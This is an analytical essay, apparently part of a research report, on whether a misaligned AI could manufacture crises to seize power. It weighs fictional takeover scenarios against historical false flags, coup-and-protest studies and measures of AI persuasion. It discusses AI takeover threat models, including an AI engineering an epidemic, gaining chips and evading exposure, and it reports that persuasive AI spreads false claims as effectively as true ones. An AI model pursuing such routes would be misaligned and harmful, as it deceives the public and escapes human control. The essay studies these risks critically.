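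The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, describes a disease that the AI "knows humanity will turn to the superintelligence to cure". A real AI would have to predict this, and governments would have other choices. If they had two comparable models, they could divide the work or use one to check the other. They could also give Sable-mini the chips but keep it off the internet, since it could read genomes and propose treatments without access. These precautions would be hardest to defend when they slowed treatment and people were dying. A rival model that traced the virus could expose the AI, as could investigators who noticed how much it had gained from the disease.

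### How much can a story show?

Clymer says his story is "not a prediction", although he finds it disturbingly plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly cautious about theirs. They write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, but that stories help show how it all "could hang together".

These scenarios are useful because a reader can check each step of the war or the epidemic, asking whether the AI has what it needs and whether each event could cause the next. If every step holds up, the plan is coherent, and nobody can dismiss manufactured crises on the ground that no one has described how one would work. AI in Context, which retold the Sable story as a video, changed several of Sable's more exotic features to make it resemble current models. The document comparing the two versions concludes that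 a risky scenario may not need major breakthroughs in how AI systems are built.

A coherent plan can still be very unlikely to work. In a story, the writer decides what the president does after an accidental strike and whether governments hand every chip to one system, but a real AI wouldn't control those decisions. If a plan depends on eight such decisions, and each could as easily go the other way, it works about once in 256 attempts. Changing the AI's memory or way of reasoning doesn't improve those odds.

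Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that there are many other plans. They expect almost all paths to lead to the same outcome, and they suggest that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one. They also say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to the book, objects that those arguments are vague and that the book offers parables where readers would expect evidence. The complaint seems fair for manufactured crises, because neither story gives a reason to think governments would usually loosen the constraints on AI in an emergency rather than tighten them.

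The book's wider argument doesn't depend on the epidemic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They could have had the developer tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have gone straight to superintelligence without a disease or any other emergency.

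## What does history show about openings that people made for themselves?

People who have manufactured real crises could not decide how governments would respond, as Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares could in their stories. Historians and courts have worked out what happened in some of these real cases, and for five there is enough evidence to compare them on the same points.

| Case | Who acted | Power they already held | Event | Response | Exposure |
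|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | Officers of Japan's army in Manchuria | About 11,000 troops on the spot | False flag: an explosion on a Japanese railway | The army conquered Manchuria against Tokyo's wishes | Wide suspicion at once, plotters' accounts after 1945 |
| Cohen Plan, 1937 | Brazilian army leaders and President Vargas | The presidency and the army | Fabrication: a forged communist plot | Congress suspended rights and Vargas became dictator | 1945 |
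| Gleiwitz, 1939 | The SS, for Hitler | A dictatorship with an army ready to invade | False flag: a fake Polish raid | Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war | 1945 |
| Lavon Affair, 1954 | Israeli military intelligence | A small spy network in Egypt | False flag: firebombs in Egyptian cities | Britain went ahead with its withdrawal from Suez | Within weeks |
| South Korea, 2024 | President Yoon and his defence minister | Command of the armed forces | Provocation: drone flights over Pyongyang | North Korea complained but did not attack | The flights at once, the motive in court in 2026 |

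### Pretexts that worked

In 1931 Japan owned a railway through Manchuria, in northeast China, and kept a force there, the Kwantung Army, to guard it. Two of its officers, Seishirō Itagaki and Kanji Ishiwara, wanted to conquer the region. They first hoped to provoke the Chinese troops nearby into starting a fight. When the war minister in Tokyo sent a general to restrain them, they decided they could no longer wait for the Chinese to react and staged an attack instead.

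On the night of 18 September 1931, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small charge beside the railway near the Manchurian city of Mukden, about 800 metres from a Chinese garrison. It damaged a metre and a half of one rail, and a train crossed the spot minutes later. The Kwantung Army, Japan's force in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and had taken the city by the following evening. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese commander, had ordered his men not to resist. The Kwantung Army's commander hadn't approved the plan, but Ishiwara Kanji, one of the officers behind it, persuaded him to support it afterwards. Within five months the army held every major town in Manchuria.

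The explosion barely mattered as an attack, but it made it much harder for Tokyo to restrain the officers. They could now present an invasion as the defence of Japanese property, and a government that recalled them would have seemed to abandon that property. According to EBSCO's *Japan Withdraws from the League of Nations*, the army then set up a separate Manchurian regime despite explicit orders not to cause more trouble, and the government collapsed in December. Historians disagree about how much restraint the officers had to overcome. Sadako Ogata treated the invasion as the officers' independent action, while James Crowley argued that civilian leaders shared the officers' general aims. If Crowley was right, the explosion achieved less than it seems to have.

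The plan did not depend on convincing many people abroad. A League of Nations commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence in October 1932, but did not say that Japanese soldiers had planted the bomb. The Office of the Historian's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* describes how the United States refused to recognise agreements that limited free commerce in the region. Neither response removed the Japanese army from Manchuria. Hanaya Tadashi, one of the plotters, published an account of the plan in 1956, eleven years after Japan had lost Manchuria for other reasons.

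Brazil's government manufactured a crisis with only a document, the Cohen Plan. President Getúlio Vargas was due to leave office after an election in January 1938. On 30 September 1937, his government announced that the army had discovered the document, which it presented as a communist plan for strikes, arson and the killing of officials. An army captain, Olímpio Mourão Filho, had written it. He also worked for the Integralists, a movement modelled on European fascism, and later said he had meant it as an exercise in imagining a communist revolt. The plan was easy to believe because Brazilian communists had attempted a real revolt two years earlier.

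Within days Congress approved a state of war, which suspended constitutional rights. The federal government used its new powers to take control of the militia in Rio Grande do Sul, whose governor, one of Vargas's strongest opponents, fled to Uruguay. On 10 November Vargas closed Congress, cancelled the election and made himself dictator. He then banned all political parties, including the Integralists. The captain who had fabricated the emergency was an Integralist, but the emergency gave its powers to Vargas and so helped to destroy the captain's own movement.

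In 1945, as the dictatorship was weakening, General Góis Monteiro admitted that the plan was a fake. He had been the army's chief of staff when it appeared. By then Vargas had benefited from it for more than seven years.

Gleiwitz is the most famous of these pretexts, but probably the least important. On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small team from the SS, the Nazi party's security force, seized a German radio station near the Polish border and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Other SS units staged attacks elsewhere on the border, and in one case left the bodies of concentration camp prisoners to pass as Polish attackers.

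Germany invaded Poland the next morning, but Hitler had signed the order before the raid. According to notes of a speech on 22 August, he promised his commanders a propaganda reason for the war, plausible or not, since nobody would later ask the victor whether he had told the truth. Few people heard the broadcast, and it didn't stop Britain and France from declaring war on 3 September. The border incidents may have helped persuade some Germans that their country was defending itself, but Hitler's opening was Poland's weak position, which the SS hadn't created. Alfred Naujocks, who led the team, described the raid in a 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trials, and some details still depend on his word.

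### Pretexts that failed

In 1954 Britain was negotiating to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal zone in Egypt. Israeli military intelligence wanted the troops to stay, and it had a network of about a dozen people in Egypt, mostly young Egyptian Jews. In July the network planted firebombs at a post office in Alexandria and at American libraries there and in Cairo. The plan was for the Egyptian authorities to blame local groups, such as the Muslim Brotherhood or the communists, and for Britain to conclude that Egypt was too unstable to be left in charge of the canal.

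On 23 July a bomb went off early in the pocket of one of the network's members outside a cinema in Alexandria. Police arrested him and soon found the others. On 27 July Britain and Egypt initialled the terms of the withdrawal. Egypt hanged two members of the network, and Pinhas Lavon, the Israeli defence minister, resigned. He denied giving the order, and the dispute over who had given it troubled Israeli politics for years and gave the affair its name.

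The faulty bomb explains how the network was exposed, but it is a weaker explanation for why the plan failed. Even if every device had worked, the firebombs were small, and Britain had strong reasons to leave an expensive base in a hostile country. The network could affect what British officials read in the newspapers but could not control their decisions. The pretext could have worked only if someone in London had wanted a reason to stay.

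Yoon Suk Yeol became president of South Korea in 2022. The country's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in wartime or a comparable national emergency. In October 2024, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over its capital, Pyongyang, three times to drop propaganda leaflets. The South's defence minister issued a vague denial, and his ministry then would neither confirm nor deny the flights (Kim, 2026, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, Associated Press). Tension rose, but no fighting followed.

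On 3 December Yoon declared martial law without a North Korean attack to cite. He accused opposition lawmakers of sympathising with the North, and complained mainly that they had impeached officials and cut his budget. Lawmakers pushed through a cordon of soldiers and police and voted to overturn martial law, which forced his Cabinet to lift it about six hours after it began. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

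Special prosecutors charged Yoon, his defence minister Kim Yong-hyun and the military counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung with sending the drones to provoke an attack. The Seoul Central District Court convicted them in June 2026 and sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years each and Yeo to 15. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced the sentences to 23 years each for Yoon and Kim and 10 for Yeo. The courts accepted much, but not all, of the prosecution's case.

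- **The purpose of the flights.** Both courts found that the operation was meant to create the conditions for martial law. The High Court, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), found that it was intended to trigger North Korean provocations and called it "highly reprehensible".
- **Self-defence.** Yoon's lawyers argued that the drones answered the thousands of balloons carrying trash that North Korea had sent south. The first court rejected this. Choi (2026), in *‘Deployment of drones over Pyongyang’ Yoon Suk-yeol sentenced to 30 years*, quotes its finding that Yoon and the minister had "deliberately created an emergency".
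- **Who planned it.** The first court found that the minister planned and led the operation and that Yoon approved it from the start. 최 (2026), in *내란특검, '평양 무인기 尹' 2심도 징역 30년 구형*, describes a memo on Yeo's phone that prosecutors presented as major evidence. It discussed striking targets to which the North would have to respond, mentioned Pyongyang and nuclear sites, and considered how to keep a low-level drone conflict going.
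- **How far they would have gone.** Prosecutors alleged that the defendants were willing to risk anything from a local clash to full-scale war. That is a claim about their state of mind, and the reported findings on purpose don't settle it.
- **Who else knew.** The prosecutors did not accuse the head of the drone command of sharing the aim. They charged him with offences that included getting subordinates to falsify documents.

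The High Court also interpreted the main charge, "benefiting the enemy", more narrowly, requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. In *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (HuffPost Korea), 박 (2026) explains that the judges didn't count the mere risk of a clash as damage and found too little proof that the defendants meant to leak military secrets. According to the headline, there was no damage at all. In *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年* (Xinhua, the Chinese news agency), 张 and 孙 (2026) report that the judges upheld the conviction on this charge and found damage in several respects. Xinhua's account fits the outcome better, because a court that requires actual damage and still convicts must have found some.

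On the day of the ruling, neither side had said whether it would appeal further. The High Court left the legality of martial law to a separate insurrection case, in which a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. Both sides have appealed that verdict.

The drone flights were therefore a fairly clear example of an attempted provocation that produced no opening. Yoon could order the flights, but he needed North Korea to respond violently, and it only complained. Nobody can know whether an armed clash would have saved his martial law. It might have made soldiers more willing to keep lawmakers out, or made the lawmakers hesitate. Itagaki and Ishiwara also needed an enemy attack in 1931, so they staged one themselves.

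### The Reichstag fire

On 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor of Germany, somebody set fire to the parliament building in Berlin. Inside, police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist. He confessed and said he had acted alone. The Nazis called the fire the start of a communist revolution, while communists abroad accused the Nazis of burning the building themselves.

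Historians still disagree about whether van der Lubbe acted alone, as he claimed. Fritz Tobias, a West German official who researched the fire in his spare time, argued around 1960 that he had, and the historian Hans Mommsen supported Tobias. Most specialists came to accept this view. Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the question in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014). He argued that one man with poor eyesight and household firelighters could hardly have set such a large fire so quickly, and that Nazi stormtroopers had probably been involved. Richard Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, rejected Hett's case because he thought it relied on unreliable witnesses and circumstantial evidence. In 2019 German newspapers published a statement from 1955 in which a former stormtrooper claimed to have driven van der Lubbe to the building when it was already burning. This doesn't settle the matter, because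 the statement was made 22 years after the fire by one man who had his own reasons to talk.

The Nazis created this crisis if stormtroopers helped van der Lubbe set the fire, and only took advantage of it if he acted alone, but what followed is the same either way. The day after the fire, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and protection from arrest without trial. Police and stormtroopers arrested thousands of communists. In late March, with the communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

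The government could move this fast because of the power it already held before the fire. Hermann Göring controlled the police in Prussia, by far the largest German state, and had enrolled tens of thousands of stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliaries the week before. Emergency decrees were also familiar, since German presidents had issued many in the preceding years. A government in that position had little need to create a crisis if something alarming would happen soon anyway. Hitler probably wouldn't have had to wait long, since an election was six days away and street violence was constant.

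### A warning in advance

Exposure came too late to stop Vargas or the Kwantung Army. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States tried to expose a pretext before anybody could use it. American officials said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack. John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, described a graphic propaganda video with corpses and with actors playing mourners.

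A fabrication works best on people who have no reason to expect one. If a government describes a planned fake video beforehand, viewers will recognise it when it appears, and officials who want to stay neutral lose an excuse for taking it seriously. The planners also have to drop the video or make another that doesn't fit the description.

But the United States asked people to believe it without seeing the evidence. Associated Press reporter Matt Lee repeatedly asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for proof. Price answered that his statement was itself the declassified information, and that he had to protect sources. Russia denied the plan. The video never appeared, which would be expected whether the disclosure had worked or there had never been a video. Russia did invade, as the officials had predicted, so their account of the video deserves more trust than it would have had alone.

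Other material did come out on 18 February, when the leaders of two Russian-backed territories in eastern Ukraine released video appeals announcing an urgent evacuation. The investigative group Bellingcat and others checked the files' metadata and found that the leaders had recorded the videos two days earlier, before the escalation they were supposedly responding to. Investigators discovered this within hours, whereas the Cohen Plan took years to expose.

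Russia invaded anyway on 24 February. The disclosure may have helped other governments agree on who was to blame, but it couldn't remove the Russian army from the border. It also depended on American agencies learning of the plan. They presumably could because a staged film needs officials to approve it and people to make it, any of whom might talk or use a tapped phone. A plot with fewer participants would be harder to discover in time.

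### Power and skill

The deceptions that worked were fairly crude. A train still ran over the damaged rail at Mukden, hardly anybody heard the Gleiwitz broadcast, and the Cohen Plan was a captain's exercise passed off as a real communist plot. This was enough because the people behind the deceptions commanded the soldiers who would respond, or had the support of those who did. Vargas didn't have to persuade his generals that the plot was real, because they were the ones presenting it.

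In these cases, people created openings through power more often than through skill alone. Even the Israeli network, the weakest of the five, had the backing of a state intelligence service. The cases include no clever outsider who started with nothing, manufactured a national emergency and came out of it in control. The closest case is Mukden, where two middle-ranking officers got a whole government to follow them, but they had an army at hand and a commander who could be persuaded.

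Yoon's failure shows that someone who manufactures a crisis needs influence over those whose responses decide whether it works. As president he commanded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, but his plan depended on North Korea's reaction, and his martial law depended on a parliament he didn't control. Vargas had far more influence over how Brazil would respond to a communist plot. A misaligned AI would usually depend on others even more than Yoon did, since any emergency powers would go to a person.

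These cases are much weaker evidence about what extreme skill could do. The plotters all had ordinary human abilities, and they differed far more in what they commanded than in how clever they were. To learn whether capability changes how many openings there are, we would want to compare agents with the same starting affordances but very different capabilities, and history doesn't offer that comparison. Power also sometimes depends on skill. Ishiwara's commander was angry when he learned of the attack, but Ishiwara still won him over. A much better persuader might have won over a more reluctant commander, or the war minister in Tokyo.

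### Missing successes and false rumours

The sample is also skewed, because it includes only plots that people discovered. All three successful pretexts became fully known after the regime behind them had lost a war or begun to lose power. Allied prosecutors had Naujocks in custody, and Góis Monteiro talked when Vargas's dictatorship was close to its end. If Germany had won the war, most histories might still describe Gleiwitz as a Polish raid. Plotters who stay in power can keep the files closed, and successors who also benefit can keep them closed for longer.

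Suppose that governments manufactured 100 crises and half of them worked. If historians uncover 40% of the successes and 80% of the failures, they will know of 20 successes and 40 failures. The success rate will look like one in three when it was one in two. These numbers are invented, but an error in this direction is plausible because failed plots often end with arrests and a trial.

Some failures also stay secret. In 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed staging attacks and blaming Cuba, as a pretext for invading it. The Kennedy administration rejected the plan, and the public learned of the documents only in the 1990s. Other governments have presumably rejected similar proposals and destroyed the records. If most plots are rejected as proposals, the true success rate could be lower than the known cases suggest.

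Rumours can lead people to the opposite mistake, believing that a real crisis was staged. An accusation of a false flag is easy to make and hard to disprove, so one follows almost every shocking attack. In 1933 exiled communists published the *Brown Book*, a bestselling account of the Reichstag fire that included forged evidence of Nazi guilt. When Matt Lee questioned the American warning in 2022, he compared its claim about actors to the theories of Alex Jones, a broadcaster who had told his audience that a real school shooting was staged.

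Suppose 20 of 1,000 crises were manufactured, and people make accusations about all 20 and about 200 of the genuine ones. Somebody who believes every rumour will count 220 manufactured crises, eleven times the true number. Somebody who accepts only the cases with confessions or court findings might count five. The few well-documented plots prove that people can make their own openings, but they can't show how often it happens. Statistical studies of coups and protests avoid part of this problem by using lists of events that were compiled without regard to hidden plots.

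## How do social scientists tell openings that were found from openings that were made?

Coups and protests tend to occur together. *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* (Gerling, 2017) reports that earlier studies found riots to be among the most reliable predictors of a coup attempt. Plotters might find an opening by waiting for riots, or make one by starting them. Rumours of a coup might also bring people onto the streets without the plotters' help, because a government that is about to fall is less frightening to defy. Or riots and coups could share a cause. A government that runs out of money may stop subsidising bread and paying its soldiers, so crowds riot and officers plot without either influencing the other.

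Suppose eight of a country's ten coups followed a riot. That number would be the same whether the plotters had waited for all eight riots or paid people to start them. The order of events doesn't help much either, since a riot the plotters arranged would also come before their coup.

An experiment could separate these explanations, but researchers would have to start riots in randomly chosen countries and count the coups that followed. Gerling instead used the weather, which can start riots and is outside politics.

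### Drought as a substitute for an experiment

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the suspected cause and has no other connection to the outcome. Here the suspected cause is protest and the outcome is a coup attempt. Plotters can pay people to protest, so the instrument is drought, which they can't cause. When the rains fail, harvests are poor, food prices rise in the cities and people protest.

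Suppose 100 drought years had 40 riots and 10 coup attempts, while 100 ordinary years had 20 riots and 6 coup attempts. Drought therefore added 20 riots and 4 coup attempts. If drought affects coups only by causing riots, one in five of the added riots led to a coup attempt. Plotters may have started some of the riots, but they should have started about as many in each group, so those riots cancel out in the subtraction.

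Gerling applied this method to 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007. The data contain 682 observations, each covering one country in one year. About 5.6% include a coup attempt, defined as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of state. Gerling measured protest by the number of days of demonstrations, strikes and riots in densely populated areas, and counted a year as a drought if less than about 459 millimetres of rain fell. This cutoff is the same everywhere, so a desert country can count as being in drought every year. Because the analysis compares each country with itself over time, the estimate relies on countries where rainfall fell below the cutoff in some years but not in others.

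In West Africa, a drought added roughly two weeks of urban protest. Gerling estimated that the extra protest raised the chance of a coup attempt in the same year by 5.49 percentage points, roughly doubling the average risk. This figure is the product of two estimates: a drought raised the logarithm of protest days by 2.651, and each one-unit increase in that logarithm raised the probability of a coup attempt by 0.0207.

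The estimate of 0.0207 has a standard error of 0.0110, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.042. For a drought year in West Africa, the effect could be anywhere from zero to about 11 percentage points. The evidence favours an effect, but not overwhelmingly.

An instrument also has to change the suspected cause by a reasonable amount. If drought had added only one riot in the example above, a single unrelated coup would have changed the answer completely. Drought does well on this test. But Gerling also used a second instrument, the world prices of exports such as oil and iron, because coups and economic growth affect each other. These prices barely predicted growth, and higher prices went with slower growth, which Gerling calls "somewhat troubling". The two instruments together fall well short of the usual standard for strength. A test that allows for weak instruments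 still rejects the idea that neither protest nor growth has an effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from protest, growth or both. Without the second instrument, the estimate for protest hardly changes (0.0190, with a standard error of about 0.010).

Drought increased protest much more in West Africa than in the other three regions, perhaps because food prices in those regions depend less on local rain. Gerling also found no clear effect of protest on successful coups. Protest clearly increased failed attempts in one of the two coup datasets, and the result was borderline in the other. Riots may persuade officers that a government is weaker than it is, so they see an opening they can't use. But only 16 to 18 of the 682 observations include a successful coup, depending on the dataset, which is too few to rule out a modest effect on successful coups.

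### Could drought cause coups without riots?

The calculation works only if drought affects coups solely through urban protest, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. But a poor harvest might also reduce tax revenue until the government pays its soldiers late and they mutiny, without any protest. The method would wrongly attribute a coup that began this way to protest.

Gerling gives several reasons to think such routes are unimportant. Ruling elites in these countries tend to get their income from natural resource exports rather than crops. The analysis also accounts for economic growth, and drought had no measurable effect on growth in this sample. In a statistical test, the instruments produced consistent estimates, which they might not have if one were faulty. However, most of the instruments are droughts in different regions, so they could share a fault and still produce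 consistent estimates.

The regional pattern is probably better evidence. Drought raised the rate of coup attempts by about six percentage points in West Africa, where it caused a lot of protest, and by almost nothing elsewhere, where it caused little. That fits Gerling's explanation, but the same pattern could also appear if West African governments depended more on the harvest for everything, including soldiers' pay.

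Other researchers now doubt rainfall as an instrument in general. *Rain, rain, go away* (Mellon 2025) reviews 289 studies and lists 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction in research that uses weather as an instrument. According to a summary by PoliSciData, these violations are often large enough to overturn published results. *Broken Instruments* (Gallen and Raymond 2021) explains how repeated use can spoil an instrument. If one study assumes that rain affects conflict only through income, and another assumes that it affects coups only through protest, each has described a route that the other needs to rule out.

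Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, used data from India to test the assumption that rainfall affects conflict only through income. Some districts lie downstream from irrigation dams, so farm incomes there depend much less on rain. Rainfall still predicted religious riots in those districts about as well as in others, which suggests that it affects riots in some way besides income. One possible explanation, from a post on the World Bank's blog, is that bad weather makes it harder for large groups to gather.

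This finding does little damage to Gerling's study, which relies on rain affecting protest but not much on how it does so. It would be a problem if the weather affected soldiers as well as crowds, for instance because a dry year leaves roads passable for army trucks.

Even with these doubts, the study is reasonable evidence that outside shocks create openings. Nobody planned the droughts, and coup attempts became more common when droughts came, at least in West Africa. This conclusion is safer than the claim about protest, because it holds even if the droughts caused coups by emptying the treasury.

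### How many of the openings did plotters make?

Gerling's method can't tell found openings from made ones, because it excludes any riots that plotters started. *Challenges with Instrumental Variables*, part of an online statistics guide, explains that such an estimate applies only to cases that the instrument changed. If drought, the instrument here, caused 20 of 100 riots, the estimate describes only those 20. It would be the same whether plotters had started 60 of the other 80 or none of them.

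Some of the 20 could also be mixed cases. A plotter might respond to a drought by handing out leaflets that blame the president for the price of bread. If it took both the drought and the leaflets to start a riot, the method would still attribute the riot to the weather, even though the plotter helped create the opening.

Gerling's results are mild, indirect evidence that plotters seldom started riots as a prelude to a coup. When Gerling compared protest and coups without using drought, the estimate was 0.0197, nearly the same as the 0.0207 from the main analysis, which used drought. If plotters had often started riots, we might expect the comparison without drought to show a stronger link, because it includes those riots. But the main estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be half or double 0.0197, and errors in the protest data could have hidden a difference.

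Researchers have to look at coups one at a time to learn who started the unrest. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* (2024) describes a study of the 242 successful military coups since 1950. Civilians supported 189 of them, or nearly 80%. The article distinguishes instigation, which comes before a coup and is meant to bring it about, from consolidation, which helps the new rulers keep power.

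In Sudan in late 2021, for example, discontented members of the transitional government organised protests in the capital, where demonstrators called on the army to step in. Days later the army removed the prime minister. In Brazil in January 2023, supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro seized the National Congress after weeks of asking the army to act, but the army didn't take over.

The 80% includes coups where civilians only helped afterwards, so it overstates the share they instigated. Instigation is also broader than creating an opening. Some civilians bribed particular officers, and in Iraq in 1963 and Afghanistan in 1978 political parties had secret cells in the army that could start a coup when told to. These methods recruit soldiers without requiring public disorder. The number of coups where civilians created disorder to bring in the army must therefore be smaller than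 189, but the article doesn't give it.

In Sudan, too, one group made the opening and another used it. The opening was exogenous to the generals if they had no part in the protests, even though the organisers had made it for their benefit. But if the generals had privately encouraged the organisers, they had helped to make it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a list of coups unless somebody has investigated what the generals said beforehand.

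Protesters can also create an opening for people they oppose. *Grist to the mill of subversion* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2020) studied governments fighting insurgents between 1950 and 2005. It found that strikes made coups more likely, while demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks did not. The paper argues that officers saw strikes as a sign that the rebels were winning over the population, and business owners wanted somebody to end them. In Argentina, military and business leaders worked together before the 1976 coup. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, the insurgents failed to mobilise workers, business leaders had no reason to back a coup, and the army didn't attempt one despite considerable protest.

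The strikers in these cases presumably didn't want a military government. Gläßel and colleagues add that the mere possibility that insurgents were behind a strike was enough to alarm officers. Koehler and Albrecht's *Revolutions and the Military* describes a similar pattern in "endgame coups", where military leaders respond to a mass uprising by taking power to preserve the regime. Those leaders probably found their openings, since the uprising threatened the system they were trying to save.

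### Do protest movements make their own opportunities?

Sociologists have had a similar argument about protest movements. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) traces it to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots in the late 1960s and others didn't. Eisinger found that riots were most likely where the city government was partly open to its citizens. In very open cities people could complain through normal channels, and in very closed ones the authorities suppressed protest before it grew.

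Doug McAdam's 1982 history of the civil rights movement applied the idea to changes over time. The cotton economy collapsed, many Black Americans moved to northern cities, and lynchings became less common. These changes made organising safer and gave politicians more reason to want Black votes. This approach, known as political opportunity theory, treated such openings mainly as features of a movement's environment, which the movement could use well or badly but had to wait for.

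But movements also change their environment. Tarrow (1996), in *States and opportunities*, distinguished static opportunities, such as lasting differences between political systems, from dynamic ones, which change within a single system. He argued that dynamic opportunities influence movements' decisions more and allow movements to create opportunities of their own. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, was a direct response to the civil rights movement, and it gave some activists new access to government.

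The same law divided the movement, because activists disagreed about whether this access would help with wider problems such as economic inequality. Other actions have closed opportunities for the people who took them or for their allies. Meyer notes that after the bombing of a federal office building, the American government increased its surveillance and prosecution of far-right groups, and they found it harder to organise.

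Whether something is an opportunity also depends on what the movement wants to achieve. Meyer's research on American campaigns against nuclear weapons found that activists attracted the most support when government policy was most hostile to them, so the best times to recruit people were bad times to change policy.

### When a concept explains too much

If movements can make opportunities, it is harder to decide what doesn't count as one. *Framing political opportunity* (Gamson and Meyer, 1996) accepts that movements make some of their openings, but warns that the concept of political opportunity could become a "sponge" that absorbs every part of a movement's environment: "Used to explain so much, it may ultimately explain nothing at all." Institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy changes had all come to count as opportunities.

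Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, argued that the theory faces a dilemma. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, then every movement has one by definition, because a movement consists of people acting together. If it covers only a short list of political conditions, the theory makes a real claim, but the claim is often false. McAdam had proposed four conditions:

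- how open the political system is
- how stable the alliances among elites are
- whether the movement has allies among those elites
- how able and willing the state is to use repression

Even the other contributors to the book where McAdam proposed this list had to add conditions to explain their own cases. One study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, even though the movement was protesting his policies there. Goodwin and Jasper also point to the gay rights movement, which grew quickly after the Stonewall riot of 1969, although Richard Nixon had just become president and McAdam himself thought political opportunities were, if anything, shrinking.

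In a larger test, Goodwin had a team of researchers read 100 books about different movements and look for McAdam's four conditions. Meyer reports that at least one of the conditions appeared in only 59 of the books. The test was rough, since the readers often disagreed about how to classify a case and some of the books were about artistic movements such as hip-hop. Still, supposedly necessary conditions should appear more often than that.

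Goodwin and Jasper suggested sorting the conditions by how long they last and whether a movement can affect them.

| | Movements can rarely affect it | Movements can often affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts longer | Constitutions, electoral systems, the state's physical capacity for repression | Laws, court decisions, administrative procedures |
| Changes faster | Accidents, scandals, shifts in elite alliances | Media coverage, opponents' actions, actual repression |

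Repression appears twice because being able to repress people is different from doing it. The American government is much better able to crush a strike than it was a century ago, but much less likely to send troops to do it. The boundaries aren't sharp. The antinuclear movement didn't cause the Chernobyl disaster, but it prolonged the effects by keeping the accident in public memory.

How researchers draw these boundaries changes what they find. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, tested several versions of political opportunity theory on data about the civil rights movement and got results that varied with how broadly they defined opportunity, what they were trying to explain, and how they assumed opportunities lead to action. A researcher who chooses a definition after seeing the data could probably find one that fits.

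The same difficulty arises with a single agent, such as the burglar who can cut the power to a street. If we define an opportunity as a dark street, we can count the dark nights, compare them with the others and ask who caused them. If we define it as any night when he could manage to rob a house, including by cutting the power himself, then a skilled enough burglar has an opportunity every night. Opportunity then no longer helps explain why he struck on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. The claim that he had an opportunity also can't be proved wrong, because every successful burglary would confirm it.

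The broad definition would also answer the question about capability before anyone looked at the evidence. A more capable agent would have more opportunities by definition, because it could bring more things about, and we would learn nothing about how often crises happen.

Excluding every opening that an agent makes would also be a mistake, because it assumes the opposite answer. A better approach is to define an opening by conditions that somebody could check before any attempt, and to investigate the cause separately. Meyer recommends a version of this when he asks for a theory that can identify missed opportunities, where a movement could have succeeded but nobody tried. In the ministry, an auditor could record every week when managers stopped reviewing requests for new servers, including weeks when the AI did nothing and weeks when the disruption was unrelated to it. The auditor would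 need this list to test whether such weeks became more common after the ministry installed a more capable system.

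## Which of the necessary skills do AI systems have now?

An auditor with such a list would also want to know whether the AI could have caused any of those weeks itself. Depending on the route, it would have to persuade people, forge evidence that survives a check, predict how governments react under pressure, or get into computers outside its own network. Researchers have mostly measured these skills one at a time. AI systems do best at breaking into computers and at open persuasion in experiments, but there is much less evidence that they could steer a real crisis.

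### Open and covert persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The figure for elite debaters, four of them world champions, was 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

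The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An AI raising a false alarm might gain less from volume, since an urgent warning to a busy official has to be short.

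What people do matters more for creating an opening than their opinions. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour. But giving up pennies from a bonus is a far smaller sacrifice than an officer makes by disobeying orders.

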